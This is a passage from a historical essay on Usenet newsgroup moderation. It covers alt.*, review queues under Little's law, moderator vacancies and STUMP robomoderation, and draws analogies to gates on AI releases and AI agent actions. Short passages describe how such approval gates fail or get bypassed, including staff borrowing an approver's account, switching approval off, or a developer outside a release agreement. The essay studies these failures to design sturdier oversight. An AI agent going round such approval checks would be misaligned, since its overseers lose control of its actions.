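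There are no lists of moderators for April and May 1986, so the changes in mod.telecom and the arms-control group can only be dated to within a few weeks. Old articles could fill in some of the missing detail, but many have not survived. George William Herbert found only three posts from an account he had used for three years, beginning in 1987. The main archive for the period came from the University of Toronto, where Henry Spencer saved articles on tape. Thomas Galloway, another early user, passed on Spencer's explanation that rising costs had led Toronto to concentrate on technical groups. A search for articles from mod.singles or mod.movies is therefore more likely to find nothing than one for mod.sources, even if people posted to all three.

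### Brian Reid's recipes

The Great Renaming also led to a large new family of newsgroups outside the backbone administrators' control. It began with Brian Reid, a moderator who belonged to the backbone circle himself. He had run mod.recipes since December 1985 as a "distributed cookbook" of recipes that he screened. The administrators wanted to call it rec.food.recipes. In Bumgarner's account, Reid objected because some of the recipes were not for food. Wiener recalled that Reid didn't want the group in the rec family at all.

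On 7 May 1987 Reid had dinner with John Gilmore and Gordon Moffett at a barbecue restaurant in Mountain View, California. Gilmore had his own complaints about the removal of net.flame and the administrators' refusal to create a group about drugs, which they feared would draw their employers' attention to Usenet. Moffett simply wanted to help.

The three agreed to start an alternative family of groups with names beginning "alt." and to distribute it over links that did not depend on the backbone. Reid's home computer and Gilmore's exchanged articles directly, and each also connected to a machine called amdahl. Reid also managed decwrl, a well-connected machine at Digital Equipment Corporation, and quietly added alt.* to the groups it carried. By the end of May four groups were active: alt.test, alt.config, alt.drugs and alt.gourmand, which now carried the recipes.

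The founders of alt.* no longer needed the backbone administrators' consent to create a group. They did not object to moderators approving articles, and Reid kept doing so. In October 1986, the header of Reid's *Answers to common questions about mod.recipes* (1986) carried an Approved line with his address at decwrl. A year later, *Answers to common questions about alt.gourmand* (1987) carried the same line and went out from the cookbook's own account, "recipes". The line shows that Reid kept using the approval mark after moving to alt.*, but both were automatic monthly postings, so it does not prove that he reread the text each time.

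The backbone administrators' decisions about new groups resembled a release gate in that they made few of them, and each affected everything people would later post under the new name. Three people with computers and telephone lines got round that gate, because no site needed the backbone's permission to carry alt.*. An agreement among AI companies on when to release models would have the same weakness if a developer outside it could publish a comparable model. That would probably be harder than the Usenet case suggests, because Reid and his friends needed a few modems, whereas training a leading AI model takes a vast amount of computing power.

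The administrators' main argument for control was also weakening, because faster modems, cheaper storage and better connections meant that most universities and public-access sites could afford to carry the talk groups and alt.*. Bernstein adds that Adams founded a company around the same time, with the transatlantic link among its assets, so some people began to earn income from traffic. He connects these changes with the end of the belief that moderation would save Usenet, but he labels the passage "almost entirely speculation". He was fairly sure of the outcome but unsure of the order of events or anyone's motives.

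The backbone circle broke up amid disputes over new groups. Bumgarner writes that Spafford alone then took charge of creating groups in the seven main families. User votes gained authority and came to decide whether a new group would have a moderator.

In one dispute, supporters of a group about sex failed to get it into the main families, and on 3 April 1988 Reid created alt.sex himself. Since alt.drugs already existed, he created alt.rock-n-roll the same afternoon and told the backbone administrators that the set had been "artistically necessary". He wrote that he would remove or moderate the music group if troublemakers took it over.

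## Reviewer workload and the growth of queues

As Usenet grew, moderators had more articles to read and no more time to read them. In *Rich $alz is still alive ??!!!??!!*, Brad Templeton (1990) estimated that the network was a few times larger than when most moderators, including Templeton, took on the job. By then some of the best-known moderated groups were weeks or months behind.

### What a moderator did for each article

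Moderators had more to do than read articles and decide whether they suited the group. Under the guidelines in the *NetNews Moderator's Handbook*, a moderator also posts the articles that pass and returns the others with an explanation. In *Policy Statement*, John Nelson (1984) promised to check that each program for mod.sources had arrived intact by mail before he sent it to the whole network. His successor, Rich Salz (1986), explained in *v06i001* that he gave every posting an issue number and a name for the archive. Bob Greene, a moderator of comp.sys.sun, the group for users of Sun workstations, sorted articles under eight topics, listed in *Moderator's Note* (Greene, 1990). He also had to maintain an archive and a mailing list that carried the same articles.

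Submissions sometimes went missing on the moderator's computer. In April 1985 Heiby, the moderator of mod.unix, complained that two weeks of appeals had produced no submissions. He then found more than 80 kilobytes of messages on his machine and apologised to everyone who had written (Heiby, 1985, *"n" key worn out?*).

In *Pitfalls of Newsgroup Moderation*, Russ Allbery (2009) warns new moderators that they will have to diagnose strange failures in news systems all over the world, because readers will blame them whether or not they are responsible. They also have to stay polite to authors who are furious about a rejection. McKeon's guide for moderators lists questions, complaints and arguments among the causes of burnout, along with the volume of messages.

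Estimates of the time moderating took vary widely. When Brandon Allbery (not Russ) wanted to give up comp.sources.misc in October 1990, he asked for a volunteer with two to four hours a week. Sydney Weinstein, in *New Moderator Needed*, a magazine column about the groups that distributed programs, thought this was too little to do the job well. When Elci (1992), in *newsgroup questions*, asked why an article sent on Friday had not appeared by Wednesday, the moderator of a newsgroup on virtual worlds replied that the group needed about two hours a day.

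Russ Allbery advises that anyone who expects more than a few articles a day needs either some programming skill or a lot of free time. He favours moderation and runs several groups himself, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the work.

### Why a queue grows before the reviewer runs out of time

Suppose *a* articles arrive each day and a moderator can review up to *c*. If *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog grows by *a* − *c* every day. But people also have to wait when *a* is smaller, because articles arrive unevenly and the moderator can't use a quiet hour on Tuesday to read articles that won't arrive until Wednesday.

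The simplest model of a review queue has one moderator, random arrivals and random review times. Articles arrive at an average rate a, and the moderator can review them at a higher average rate c. In the long run, the number of articles in review rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n, so the probability of having n + 1 articles in review is a/c times the probability of having n. The average number in review is therefore a/(c − a), including the one the moderator is reading.

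Little's law then turns the number of articles into a waiting time. It states that the average number of items in review equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. The law holds for almost any queue that stays stable over a long period, whatever order the reviewer works in. In the simple model, it gives an average time of 1/(c − a) days. For a moderator who can review 30 articles a day, the results are:

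| Articles arriving per day | Average time in review | Average number in review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.6 hours | 1 |
| 24 | 4 hours | 4 |
| 27 | 8 hours | 9 |
| 29 | 24 hours | 29 |
| 33 | Keeps rising | Rises by 3 a day |

Going from 24 articles to 29 adds about a fifth to the work and makes the wait six times as long. A moderator who seems to be coping may therefore be close to serious delays. Real delays would also be longer than those in the table, because the moderator in the model is always available, while a volunteer reads only in the evening or at the weekend.

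Backlogs can also be slow to clear. If a moderator who can review 30 articles a day receives 33 a day for a month, about 90 pile up. If arrivals then drop to 24 a day, the moderator can review six old articles a day and clear the backlog in about 15 days. At 29 arrivals a day, clearing it takes about three months.

Early in October 1989, the organiser of a mailing list about computer security reported about 350 unanswered requests to join, as Lyndon Nerenberg recalled in *subscribing to the security list*. By the 22nd there were 637. Nerenberg suspected that the organiser's notice had brought in more requests, and suggested finding another moderator.

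A moderator who cannot keep up can let people wait longer, look at each article less closely, accept fewer submissions, or find more reviewers. Between them, the Sun group and the source-code groups tried all four.

### The Sun group

John Watson complained in *what is the delay?* (April 1989) that articles were appearing in comp.sys.sun about three weeks after the date on them. He had used the group as a quick first source of information and now treated it as a last resort. The moderator replied that 100 kilobytes of postings arrived every day and that running the group was only part of their job. By Little's law, that arrival rate and a three-week wait would mean about two megabytes of articles in review at any time.

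The moderator joked that the group was probably still faster than Sun's telephone hotline. A reader pointed out in *what is the delay* that the hotline took just under a week, while a question and its posted answer took six weeks in total. So most people answered by private mail, which helped the person who had asked but nobody else with the same problem.

Dave Mack created alt.sys.sun in September 1989 as an unmoderated "fast channel" to avoid the wait at comp.sys.sun. In *alt.sys.sun created*, Mack (1989) put the usual delay there at two to three weeks and observed that most of the group's articles were now questions. He expected the new group to contain more rubbish as well as more useful answers.

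If a delay of two to three weeks really was normal for months, the simple model implies that the moderator could review just one more article every three weeks than came in, which would be an odd coincidence. More likely, the delay stopped growing because people who couldn't wait went elsewhere or sent their answers by mail. A queue can then stay the same length for a long time while the group loses its most useful contributions.

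Greene's trouble began when he changed jobs in July 1990 and had to run the group over a poor connection. After several weeks offline in September, he announced that he would travel back to Rice University for a weekend to bring everything up to date (Greene, 1990, *Editor's Note*). He warned that he would then be offline again, with another big clear-out after 22 October. In mid-November he moved part of the work to a local machine to save time (Greene, 1990, *Moderator's Notes (Nov 16 1990)*), but eleven days later he was two weeks behind.

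An absence alone doesn't have to cause lasting delays. In February 1990, Brandon Allbery had 20 items waiting after a car accident kept him away from comp.sources.misc. He wrote in *v10INF4* (Allbery, 1990) that he planned to send them all out that night. Greene's backlog, however, kept coming back, which suggests that his new job had left him too little time even when he was connected.

By late November Greene was having doubts about moderation itself. He wrote in *All things in moderation?* (Greene, 1990) that opening the group to everyone seemed more reasonable each time he handled a two-week-old request marked "URGENT". He asked readers what they thought, and about 95% of the roughly 150 replies favoured keeping moderation, even if it meant slow responses.

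That result probably overstates support among all Sun users. The people who answered were still reading a slow group, even though alt.sys.sun had been available for over a year to anyone who had lost patience. One supporter of moderation said the following April that he read both groups. Having an open group alongside made the delay in the moderated one easier to tolerate.

Cathy Foulston, a system administrator at Rice, took over the mailing lists in December, but Greene still did all the reviewing. In April 1991, *Call For Discussion #2* (Greene, 1991) reopened the question and proposed a binding vote. Some readers said they would rather wait than see the rubbish. So little was arriving that one reader had begun checking for a failed connection. Another said that a group with a delay of a week or more was no place to ask for urgent help and that its purpose should change.

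The eventual solution was to stop moderating most of the articles. That December, users approved six replacement groups, each with 662 to 722 votes in favour and at most 68 against. David Lawrence's *New Groups Summary* (1991) lists only comp.sys.sun.announce as moderated and schedules the old group for removal on 20 January 1992. Questions about hardware, software and administration no longer needed approval.

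### Source code

Computer programs took longer to review than questions about workstations. When Salz took over mod.sources in June 1986, he had five postings waiting. He usually sent items out within 24 hours and might hold one for a couple of days if he couldn't get it to work. Less than two years later, after the group had become comp.sources.unix, Salz joked in *v13INF1* (1988) about requests that he "stop vanishing for two months".

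By June 1991 the usual wait was several months, as Weinstein (1991) reported in *On The Networks*. Salz required authors to supply documentation, a list of files and instructions for building the program. He checked whether the program would run on different systems, compiled it, and tried it out. These checks were more thorough than those he described in 1986, so the longer wait came partly from his stricter standard and partly from the growth of the network.

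The neighbouring group, comp.sources.misc, was run for speed. Its moderator did no testing and rejected only articles that weren't programs, according to the group's policy statement, *v06INF1* (1989), which advised that anything worth testing probably belonged in comp.sources.unix. Users knew that the moderator didn't test submissions, so the approval was not a rubber stamp.

Even this lighter review depended on one person being able to connect. On 9 March 1990, less than a month after clearing the queue that had followed his accident, Allbery listed 25 more items waiting and blamed network trouble (Allbery, 1990, *v10INF6*). The items made up only ten programs, because authors had split the larger ones into parts, so he faced fewer separate decisions than there were items on the list.

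Many authors appear to have preferred the faster group. By late September 1991, comp.sources.unix had published nothing since June, while comp.sources.misc had carried about 40 packages in two months. Weinstein concluded in *Where Have All The Sources Gone* that people were fed up with the tested groups. Faults still had to be found, but everyone now received the faulty programs and then the corrections, whereas previously the author and a reviewer would have sorted out many of the problems in private.

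Other users wanted to keep the checks and share the work. In the 1990 exchange where he described Usenet's growth, Templeton suggested that each reader contribute a few dollars a year to pay a moderator. With 30,000 readers, even one dollar each would have raised $30,000. David Brooks (1990) proposed in *Group Moderation?* that several moderators share one submission address, and Mike Murphy suggested sending programs to reviewers, as scientific journals do.

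Andrew Patrick, who worked for Canada's Department of Communications, volunteered to run a similar group, comp.sources.reviewed. Users approved it by 270 votes to 54. Patrick would choose reviewers with different kinds of Unix systems, send them each submission, and publish it if they found it suitable. If a program needed no changes, the aim was to publish it within one to two months.

The extra reviewers did not make the group fast. Weinstein was already calling it slow by September 1991, though according to its status reports the delays came from authors who hadn't returned corrected programs. Time spent waiting for an author counts in Little's law if the program remains in the queue, and adding a reviewer can't shorten it. Adding reviewers also doesn't increase capacity proportionally when several of them examine the same program. Three people who all read every item can get through no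 more items than one person working at the same speed, although they may catch more faults.

The group was still running in October 1994, when David Boyd posted an introduction to it and announced guides for submitters and reviewers (Boyd 1994, *v04INF1*). In mid-1992 it had published only three items in two months, while comp.sources.unix, which was running normally again, had published 23. Weinstein's *Normal is Wonderful* reported that, for the first time in several years, no source group was stalled.

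The improvement in comp.sources.unix did not last long. By January 1993 the developer of a printing program had sent a large correction to the open group alt.sources because of the long delay at comp.sources.unix. When comp.sources.unix restarted under Paul Vixie around the new year, Weinstein noted in *It's Back?* that many of the programs were more than a year old. This is hard to reconcile with the 1992 declaration that the backlog had been cleared. Some submissions may have been left behind, or contributors may have sent in old programs.

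In a later column on the Dr. Dobb's website, Weinstein described Vixie clearing the backlog quickly and joking about authors who now wanted immediate publication instead of ten-month delays. According to the handbook's *Appendix A*, people have flooded related groups with calls of "Off with their head!" when a moderator fell silent, and answering these calls can use up the time the moderator needs for posting.

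### When AI supplies the submissions

Software maintainers can face a similar problem when AI programs report security flaws. An AI program can search for flaws without getting tired, but a maintainer still has to reproduce each one, decide whether it matters, and fix it without breaking something else. Suppose a company publishes a list of flaws its AI has found, with 200 marked as fixed and another 4,800 reported to maintainers.

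Fixed flaws would then be 4% of the total. That percentage doesn't show how long the reports have been waiting, so it isn't enough to establish a severe backlog. If most of the reports were only a few days old, maintainers could be fixing flaws quickly. Using Little's law would also require the rate at which reports arrived or the average time until a fix. Some flaws listed as unfixed might already have been repaired, and maintainers might have decided that other reports were wrong or unimportant.

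The 4,800 reports would also be split into separate queues for each project. Someone who maintains a small library can't hand a difficult report to a less busy person on an unrelated project, who may not know the code. A few projects could be badly overloaded while most have no trouble.

The Usenet remedies also work differently here. Readers merely had to do without a program while it waited in Salz's queue, but an unfixed flaw remains in software that people are using, so longer waits are more dangerous. Reviewing repairs less closely is risky too, because a hasty repair can introduce another fault.

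Maintainers could accept fewer reports by asking for more evidence with each one, much as Salz required documentation and a list of files. Such a requirement once discouraged careless submissions because it took the author an evening to meet, but an AI program can write tidy documentation for a worthless report in seconds. A demonstration that the maintainer can run would be more useful because it is harder to fake and makes the report quicker to check. Senders can help by checking their reports before submitting them and sending the most serious flaws first.

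An output gate has a shorter visible queue than a moderated newsgroup. If each AI agent stops after a request until the user answers, ten agents can have at most ten requests waiting. The delay shows up as idle agents, and the user can restart them at once by clicking "approve". A moderator with a full mailbox was also tempted to clear the backlog by approving articles, but a newsgroup author couldn't send another hundred as soon as the first was approved.

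## What happens when a moderator stops

When a newsgroup's moderator stops working, no new articles appear, however many people want to post. Submissions go to a mailbox nobody reads, or a relay sends them back. In an unmoderated group, a few loyal users can keep posting until others return, but "a moderated group without a moderator is dead," as the Big-8 Management Board writes in its guide to vacancies. Readers can't install a replacement themselves, because the relays keep using the address on the official list.

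A user who knows how news servers work can sometimes still post to a group whose moderator has stopped. In early 2025 articles were still appearing in rec.arts.movies.reviews, which had no registered moderation address. According to the Big-8 Management Board's *2nd RfD* (2025), a proposal to delete abandoned groups, the only active poster seemed to be adding the Approved line without a moderator and using a server that allowed it. Articles posted in the normal way still did not appear.

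### How many groups fell silent

In November 2006 Jim Riley, who had also studied the early votes on new groups, counted 131 moderated groups that had been inactive for at least two years. According to the Board's guide, roughly 10 to 20 more become inactive each year.

In his guide, last revised in March 1997, McKeon put the number of moderated groups in the eight main families at more than 280. Losing 10 to 20 of 280 groups a year is a failure rate of 3.6% to 7.1%. If that rate stayed the same, half the groups would fall silent in about 9 to 19 years.

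But McKeon's total is almost ten years older than Riley's count. If there were 400 groups by 2006, the annual loss would be only 2.5% to 5%. If there were still 280, and 131 were already silent, the losses would come out of the remaining 149, and the annual loss would be 7% to 13%. A moderated group probably had a substantial chance of falling silent within 20 years, but the exact rate is unknown.

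The Board warns that a group without traffic may have working moderation but no users. Horton's news.announce.important, for example, was silent but still had a moderator. Some of the 131 groups had probably lost their readers before their moderators left.

Evans (2023), a member of the Board, listed 102 groups in *Current Big-8 Moderated Groups with no moderator*. Two years later the Board proposed deleting 99 groups, 91 of which had been on Evans's list. The groups proposed for deletion included comp.sources.games, formerly mod.sources.games, and comp.sys.sun.announce, the one group that Sun users had kept moderated in 1991.

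The Big-8 Management Board's *Minutes/2025-05-23* (2025) record that the Board approved the deletion by three votes to none. By then one volunteer, Ivan Shmakov, had provided moderation addresses for four of the groups, but only after years of vacancy and a threat of deletion.

### How the Board looks for a missing moderator

The Board begins what it calls a Moderator Vacancy Investigation when somebody reports a long-inactive group where attempts to post produce an error or no response. The Board tries the moderator's published e-mail addresses and may post to the group like any other user. If it can't reach the moderator, it publishes a formal notice in the group itself and in two groups about Usenet administration.

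After more than 24 months of inactivity, the Board presumes that the moderator has gone. A moderator can disprove this by answering an article that arrived through the group's submission address, even privately by e-mail. This test is sensible because it checks that the address works and that the moderator reads what arrives there, without requiring the moderator to approve anything.

If there is no answer, the Board can appoint a volunteer, delete the group, leave it to a moderation program, or open it to everyone. The Board discourages opening a group, which it describes in its standard notice as "likely to cause more harm than good". Two users argued for opening groups during the 2025 debate on deletion, and Ivo Gandolfo replied that many servers would not apply the change properly. A Board member looking through old investigations found that the Board had once offered this option in its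 notices but later removed it (Big-8 Management Board, 2024).

Complaints about the quality of moderation don't count. A moderator who is paying attention to submissions may reject every one of them, and by long tradition nobody interferes. The Board says it is not "a super-moderator above all others". A good argument for this rule is that without it, any rejected author could appeal to a few volunteers who know little about the subject. But the rule also protects a moderator who approves everything unread, since that moderator can answer a test message as easily as a careful one can. Allbery tells users to pick moderators they trust, because replacing one who doesn't want to leave takes egregious conduct and then months of fighting.

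The procedure can work well once it starts. Users created soc.history.war.world-war-ii in 1994 and gave it a moderator mainly to keep Holocaust deniers from taking over the discussion. On 7 June 2017 Stephen Graham, the group's last moderator, reported that robomod.net, which handled the group's moderation, had failed catastrophically. That October he wrote that the system was still down and that most readers had probably found other forums. He died in 2019.

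A formal investigation did not begin until 28 September 2023, after a former participant known as Bixby offered to take over. The Big-8 Management Board's *Moderator Vacancy Investigation* (2023) traced Graham's last messages and reported his death. The Board also posted the notice to two related groups where some former participants still wrote, because its members didn't know the community and couldn't judge whether Bixby would suit it. One former participant replied that he missed the group and had been unhappy when Graham refused to suggest somewhere else for its last few members to meet.

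The group began accepting articles again in January 2024, as the Big-8 Management Board announced the following month. It had been inactive for six and a half years, and the formal search for a successor took only about the last three months of that time.

### Burnout, fire and retirement

Gene Spafford gave up the lists of newsgroups and moderators, and the introductory articles for new users, that he had posted for years. He thought he had begun in April 1982, though according to the Board's own history he took over the list of newsgroups in 1984. In *That's all, folks* (1993), he wrote that he was "burned out". He had come to feel that the work was futile because people ignored the advice and kept asking questions that the articles already answered.

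A warning had come a few years earlier, when pneumonia and poor time management kept him from posting for four months. Few people noticed. Most of those who wrote asked when the lists would come out, and hardly anyone asked whether something had happened to him.

Spafford chose his successors but had no control over who would follow them. David Lawrence took over the lists and Mark Moraes the articles for new users, and Spafford predicted that they would burn out too. The lists later passed from Lawrence to Russ Allbery's team. But by August 2020 Kathy Morgan, the moderator of the group for new users, news.announce.newusers, no longer had access to Usenet, according to the Big-8 Management Board (2020). In 2023 the group was on Evans's list of vacancies.

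A moderator who has to stop because of an accident has no time to choose a successor. Steve Christensen, who had warned of forged approvals in 2004, founded and moderated MathGroup, a mailing list and newsgroup for users of the program Mathematica. It had run for about 25 years when a fire badly damaged the house in North Carolina where he lived and worked. Christensen told members of another Mathematica forum that none of the computers that ran the group could be saved. His usual e-mail addresses had also stopped working, so he had trouble telling people what had happened.

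After the fire interrupted the Mathematica newsgroup, Christensen expected to recover the data and was buying new machines to restart the service. The newsgroup was among the 99 groups on the 2025 deletion list but had not been on Evans's list two years earlier, so something other than the fire may have ended it.

Tim Skirvin's departure was slower. In *[ADMIN] Stepping down as moderator* (2012), Skirvin asked on 1 June whether anyone wanted to take over humanities.philosophy.objectivism, a group about the ideas of Ayn Rand. By 26 June he had found nobody and announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He needed to shut down an ageing home computer and its network connection. A program handled routine approvals, but he had not had time to maintain it, and he found the prospect of replacing 17-year-old code "daunting".

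Skirvin was giving up five groups. He had found a successor for one, and the co-moderators of another would carry on without him. A third would move its discussion to an unmoderated group. The Rand group and comp.std.announce had no one to take over. Two days before the end of the month, Paul Robinson offered to run the Rand group at his own expense. Whatever became of that offer, the group was on the Board's lists of vacancies in 2023 and 2025. Almost 13 years after Skirvin left, comp.std.announce became one of the four groups that Shmakov took on.

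Two more of Skirvin's groups, both about comics, came up in October 2024, when a user reported that one had no working address. The Big-8 Management Board's *Minutes/2024-10-25* (2024) record that a member investigated and found that Skirvin had retired. Evans had listed both groups as vacant 20 months earlier, so even people whose job was to track vacancies could lose track of them.

### Volunteers without a working system

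A willing successor may still be unable to start. Frank Kotler, who moderated comp.lang.asm.x86, a group about low-level PC programming, died in May 2024. By the time the Big-8 Management Board published its notice, *Moderator Vacancy Investigation* (2024), that September, Terje Mathisen had offered to take over. He contributed to the group, had the technical skills, and already ran its submissions mailbox. Robert Prins was willing to join him in a team, which the notice called "a far more resilient solution" than a single moderator.

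According to the Big-8 Management Board's *Minutes/2025-05-02* (2025), the group had three volunteers by May 2025. It also had an address, but still no moderation system to turn submissions into approved articles. The Board was discussing how to set one up with Mathisen in late June, more than a year after Kotler's death.

This fits what experienced administrators had told the new Board in 2020, that changing the moderator on the official list was technically easy but finding someone with the necessary skills and equipment could be hard (Big-8 Management Board's *Minutes/2020-07-17* (2020)). The outcome was better for comp.os.plan9, where the Board opened its investigation on 28 October 2024 and announced two working moderators on 3 January 2025, although Evans had listed the group as vacant almost two years before.

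### The Board's own vacancy

The Big-8 Management Board ran out of members in 2017. Members served 18-month terms, and by the end of that year everyone chosen in 2015 had resigned or let their term expire, Evans (2020) told a software conference. After that, he said, no one created newsgroups, removed abandoned ones or did any other maintenance. (One version of his slides on the Board's website says the Board ran out of members in 2014, which is hard to reconcile with members being chosen in 2015.)

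Todd McComb, one of the Board's founders, gave a milder account. He said the Board had "fizzled out" after working well for about a decade, but that he and Allbery had kept the basic machinery running and handled some uncontroversial requests (Big-8 Management Board's *Minutes/2020-06-12* (2020)). Both accounts may be right, since changing an address takes much less effort than searching for a new moderator.

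Some groups lost their moderators around the time the Board failed. The World War II group failed that same year. In July 2018 Scott Hazen Mueller told McComb that he was shutting down the computers that several more groups depended on. Users began getting messages from the relay that it had no moderator information for those groups. McComb knew about the problem, but there was no Board to look for new moderators.

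Evans and Tristan Miller, who had met through Reddit, took over in a video call with three former members on 25 April 2020. The old website's server crashed before they could get into it, according to Evans's slides, *Reviving Usenet*. The key for signing official messages was so old that newer software couldn't verify it. If McComb and Allbery had also disappeared, the new members would have found it much harder to prove they were in charge.

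The Board is still small. Three people attended its meeting on 9 April 2026, where they discussed letting more people vote on new members (Big-8 Management Board's *Minutes/2026-04-09* (2026)). A week later its account held €98.63, which was not enough to repay two of them for about €100 of web hosting and a $200 computer account. The discussion of the shortfall ended with a request for donations from the members themselves (Big-8 Management Board's *Minutes/2026-04-16* (2026)).

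### Groups that lasted

Some moderators stayed for decades. John Levine ran mod.compilers before the Great Renaming and was still running its successor, comp.compilers, when he wrote *Free Speech and ARPAnet?* (2015). In May 2026, at least 39 years after he started, he told a Unix history mailing list that he still moderated the group (quoted in Cross, *Anyone still using USENET?*, 2026). Peter Neumann founded the digest behind comp.risks in 1985 and edited it for more than three decades.

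One committed person can therefore keep a moderated group running for a very long time. But these groups are well known because they lasted, and they don't show how many equally committed moderators fell ill or changed jobs after two years. Levine has also never left comp.compilers, so we don't know whether the group would continue without him.

news.announce.newgroups, which carried proposals for new groups, changed moderators several times. Greg Woods began moderating it in August 1989. Eliot Lear joined as his backup in January 1990, took over, and chose Lawrence as his successor in February 1991. Allbery started helping Lawrence in 1997 and, with two colleagues, replaced him in 2002. Lear and Allbery had both learned the job before they became responsible for it. The Big-8 Management Board's *How the Management of the Big-8 Developed* traces the Board back to Allbery's team.

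comp.dcom.telecom had an orderly change too. In 2023 its moderator, Bill Horne, found his own replacement and kept the same submission address (Big-8 Management Board's *Minutes/2023-06-16* (2023)).

### Which remedies worked

Allbery, who had watched many groups, says that groups with one moderator are "very prone to dying off" and recommends a team. The Board's lists of vacancies can't confirm this because they don't record how many moderators each group had. Skirvin's groups offer a small comparison. They lost the same moderator at the same time, and the one with co-moderators didn't need to search for a replacement. That group may also have been livelier, which would explain why it had co-moderators.

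A team of moderators can also shrink until nobody is left. The charter of the World War II group provided for several moderators, who could add colleagues by majority vote and remove an inactive one by a two-thirds vote. But as Bixby pointed out, Graham had been alone for some years, and once he stopped, nobody was left to vote. The Board also emptied, even though it had several members and fixed terms. A written rule helps only if somebody outside the team, or at least somebody still active, notices when the team shrinks and makes it recruit.

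Users disagree about whether to appoint a moderator who has no backup. Adam Kerman, answering Evans's 2023 list, said there was no point in appointing a new moderator without a small team and a succession policy. When Bixby volunteered alone, Rayner Lucas, a Board member, wrote that one moderator was "infinitely better than none at all". Lucas is right about a group that is already dead, since a second failure would leave it no worse off. Kerman's condition makes more sense for a new group, or for any gate that people will come to depend on.

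A backup also has to be able to do the work. Allbery advises moderators to give their backups current copies of the programs, instructions and data, and to make sure colleagues have their phone numbers. Christensen's fire is a reason to keep those copies in another building. misc.legal.moderated had a second person who understood its equipment, Jonathan Kamens. When approved articles stopped appearing in October 2024, the group's moderator reported the problem, and Kamens traced it to a temporary fault in the internet's address system and began looking for a way to get earlier warning.

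Interim management has been tested the least. The Board's guide suggests posting a regular notice of the vacancy and redirecting an abandoned group's submissions so that a possible successor can see what people are sending. In the World War II group, the relay was still returning submissions to their senders six years after the failure, so nobody could use them to judge whether the group was worth reviving.

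The vacancy rates are a poor guide to how long an AI developer would go without an approver. Usenet's moderators were unpaid and many of their readers were leaving, whereas a company can hire a replacement and has a strong reason to do so. For the same reason, its staff are unlikely to wait if approvals stop. If the only person allowed to approve an agent's actions falls ill, colleagues with a deadline may borrow that person's account or switch off the approval requirement, much as the film reviewer found a lenient server. A trained deputy with separate access could approve the actions instead, which would leave colleagues no excuse for bypassing approval.

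A company could lose its release reviewers without anyone noticing. Companies make few release decisions, so two of the three people who understand the tests might leave between one model and the next. The company would discover the gap just before a launch, when it has the least time to train anyone. It could find out earlier by running a practice review between launches, with the deputy in charge and the usual reviewer unavailable.

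## Automatic moderation and sorting before human review

By the mid-1990s, some moderators no longer read every article. A program approved or rejected routine articles under rules the moderators had set, and people read the rest. Usenet users called this robomoderation. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI added a similar system to their programming assistants, with an AI model making most of the decisions.

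### STUMP and its trusted posters

In *Please criticize PGP-based robomoderator*, Chudov (1996) asked a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts to look for weaknesses in a program he had written for soc.culture.russian.moderated, a group that users had just voted to create. He released it as STUMP, the Secure Team-based Usenet Moderation Program. It checked each article against the group's style rules, a blacklist, a "white list" of trusted posters and a list of suspicious words. Most articles came from trusted posters, and the program approved them itself. It sent the doubtful ones to the human moderators, who replied with simple commands. It signed approved articles with Rose's PGP Moose.

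According to McKeon, a moderator usually added an address to the list of trusted posters after reading and approving the first article from it. The program then approved that person's next article automatically. Other rules depended on the text. A program might approve only articles that did not repeat a recent one and had enough new writing alongside the quotations. Phrases such as "make money fast" could send an article to a moderator.

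STUMP's automatic report on the Russian group for 31 December 1996 lists 1,705 articles approved since the previous report, 1,504 of them automatically, and 129 rejected. The group also added 39 people to the trusted list in that time. The report does not give the length of the period, and the moderators' own test messages inflated the counts.

The program therefore made at least 82% of the decisions, and people read at most 330 of the 1,834 articles. If people made all the rejections, they rejected 39% of what they read. A moderator who read everything and made the same choices would have rejected 7%. Rejecting articles was a normal part of the job, which may have helped moderators stay alert. Nobody counted how many of the 1,504 automatic approvals were mistakes.

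How much work was left for people depended mainly on how readily a group trusted its posters. Chudov gave 80% as a low estimate of the share STUMP could handle and expected most groups to settle at 85–90%. A group about Windows 95 required five approved articles in a row before it trusted anyone, so its moderators had more to read.

Four newsgroups were using STUMP by January 1997. Chudov, in *Making Moderation Easy*, an undated later guide, put the number at about 23. He had also written WebSTUMP, which let a team of moderators work through one shared queue in a web browser. Baird Stafford, who contributed to the guide, pointed out that with five moderators, someone would attend to the queue at least five times a day. That mattered most to newcomers, whose articles had to wait for a human moderator.

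### Forged names and absent moderators

A list of trusted posters works only if the program can tell who wrote an article. In October 1999 someone planned to use STUMP for a proposed newsgroup about Scientology. Jay Denebeim, who had written a robomoderator that needed no human input, warned that a white list would not work there because attackers were already forging everybody's name. STUMP could check PGP signatures, but posters chose whether to use them, so attackers could still forge the name of a trusted poster who had not opted in.

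Allbery warned moderators that if they all went on holiday at once, that would be when "the automation will break and spew thousands of posts all over Usenet". He was giving advice with some humour, not describing a particular incident. Still, a robomoderated group may fail open while its moderators are away, which a group moderated by hand can't do. A robomoderated group can also fall silent, as the World War II group did.

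A program that keeps working can hide the loss of the human moderators. If every moderator of the Russian group had quit, articles from trusted posters, which made up most of the group, would have continued to appear, while newcomers' articles stayed in the queue. Regular readers might not have noticed for months, whereas in an ordinary moderated group they would have realized something was wrong when new articles stopped appearing.

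Somebody also has to maintain the software, and Tim Skirvin had no time to do that before he gave up his newsgroups. STUMP went years without maintenance before volunteers from the Big-8 Management Board adopted it. The GNU Project's *STUMP* (2020) page now lists it as official GNU software. Paul Schleck, replying to Miller (2021) in *Big-8 Management Board finances*, called STUMP the last practical moderation package that people could install and use without much adaptation. Two years later, Board volunteer Jason wrote in *add "Auto-Submitted"* that it mostly worked but needed a complete rewrite.

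### The mod.* hierarchy of 1997

The backbone administrators' plan for an all-moderated network had been unrealistic because there were too few moderators. By 1997 robomoderation seemed to offer a way around that shortage. *The mod.\* Manifesto* (Skirvin, 1997) proposed a new family of groups with the old "mod." prefix. Every group would have a moderator, and Skirvin expected simple programs to moderate a large proportion of them.

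Skirvin and his colleagues, who called themselves the Mod Squad, wanted to relieve the pressure on other groups. He wrote that more than 90% of the articles in some alt.* groups were off topic, and that attempts to impose moderation on existing groups had led to large fights. In the new family, anyone willing to moderate a group could create one through an automatic "creation-bot". Standard moderation programs would let people moderate even if they couldn't write their own.

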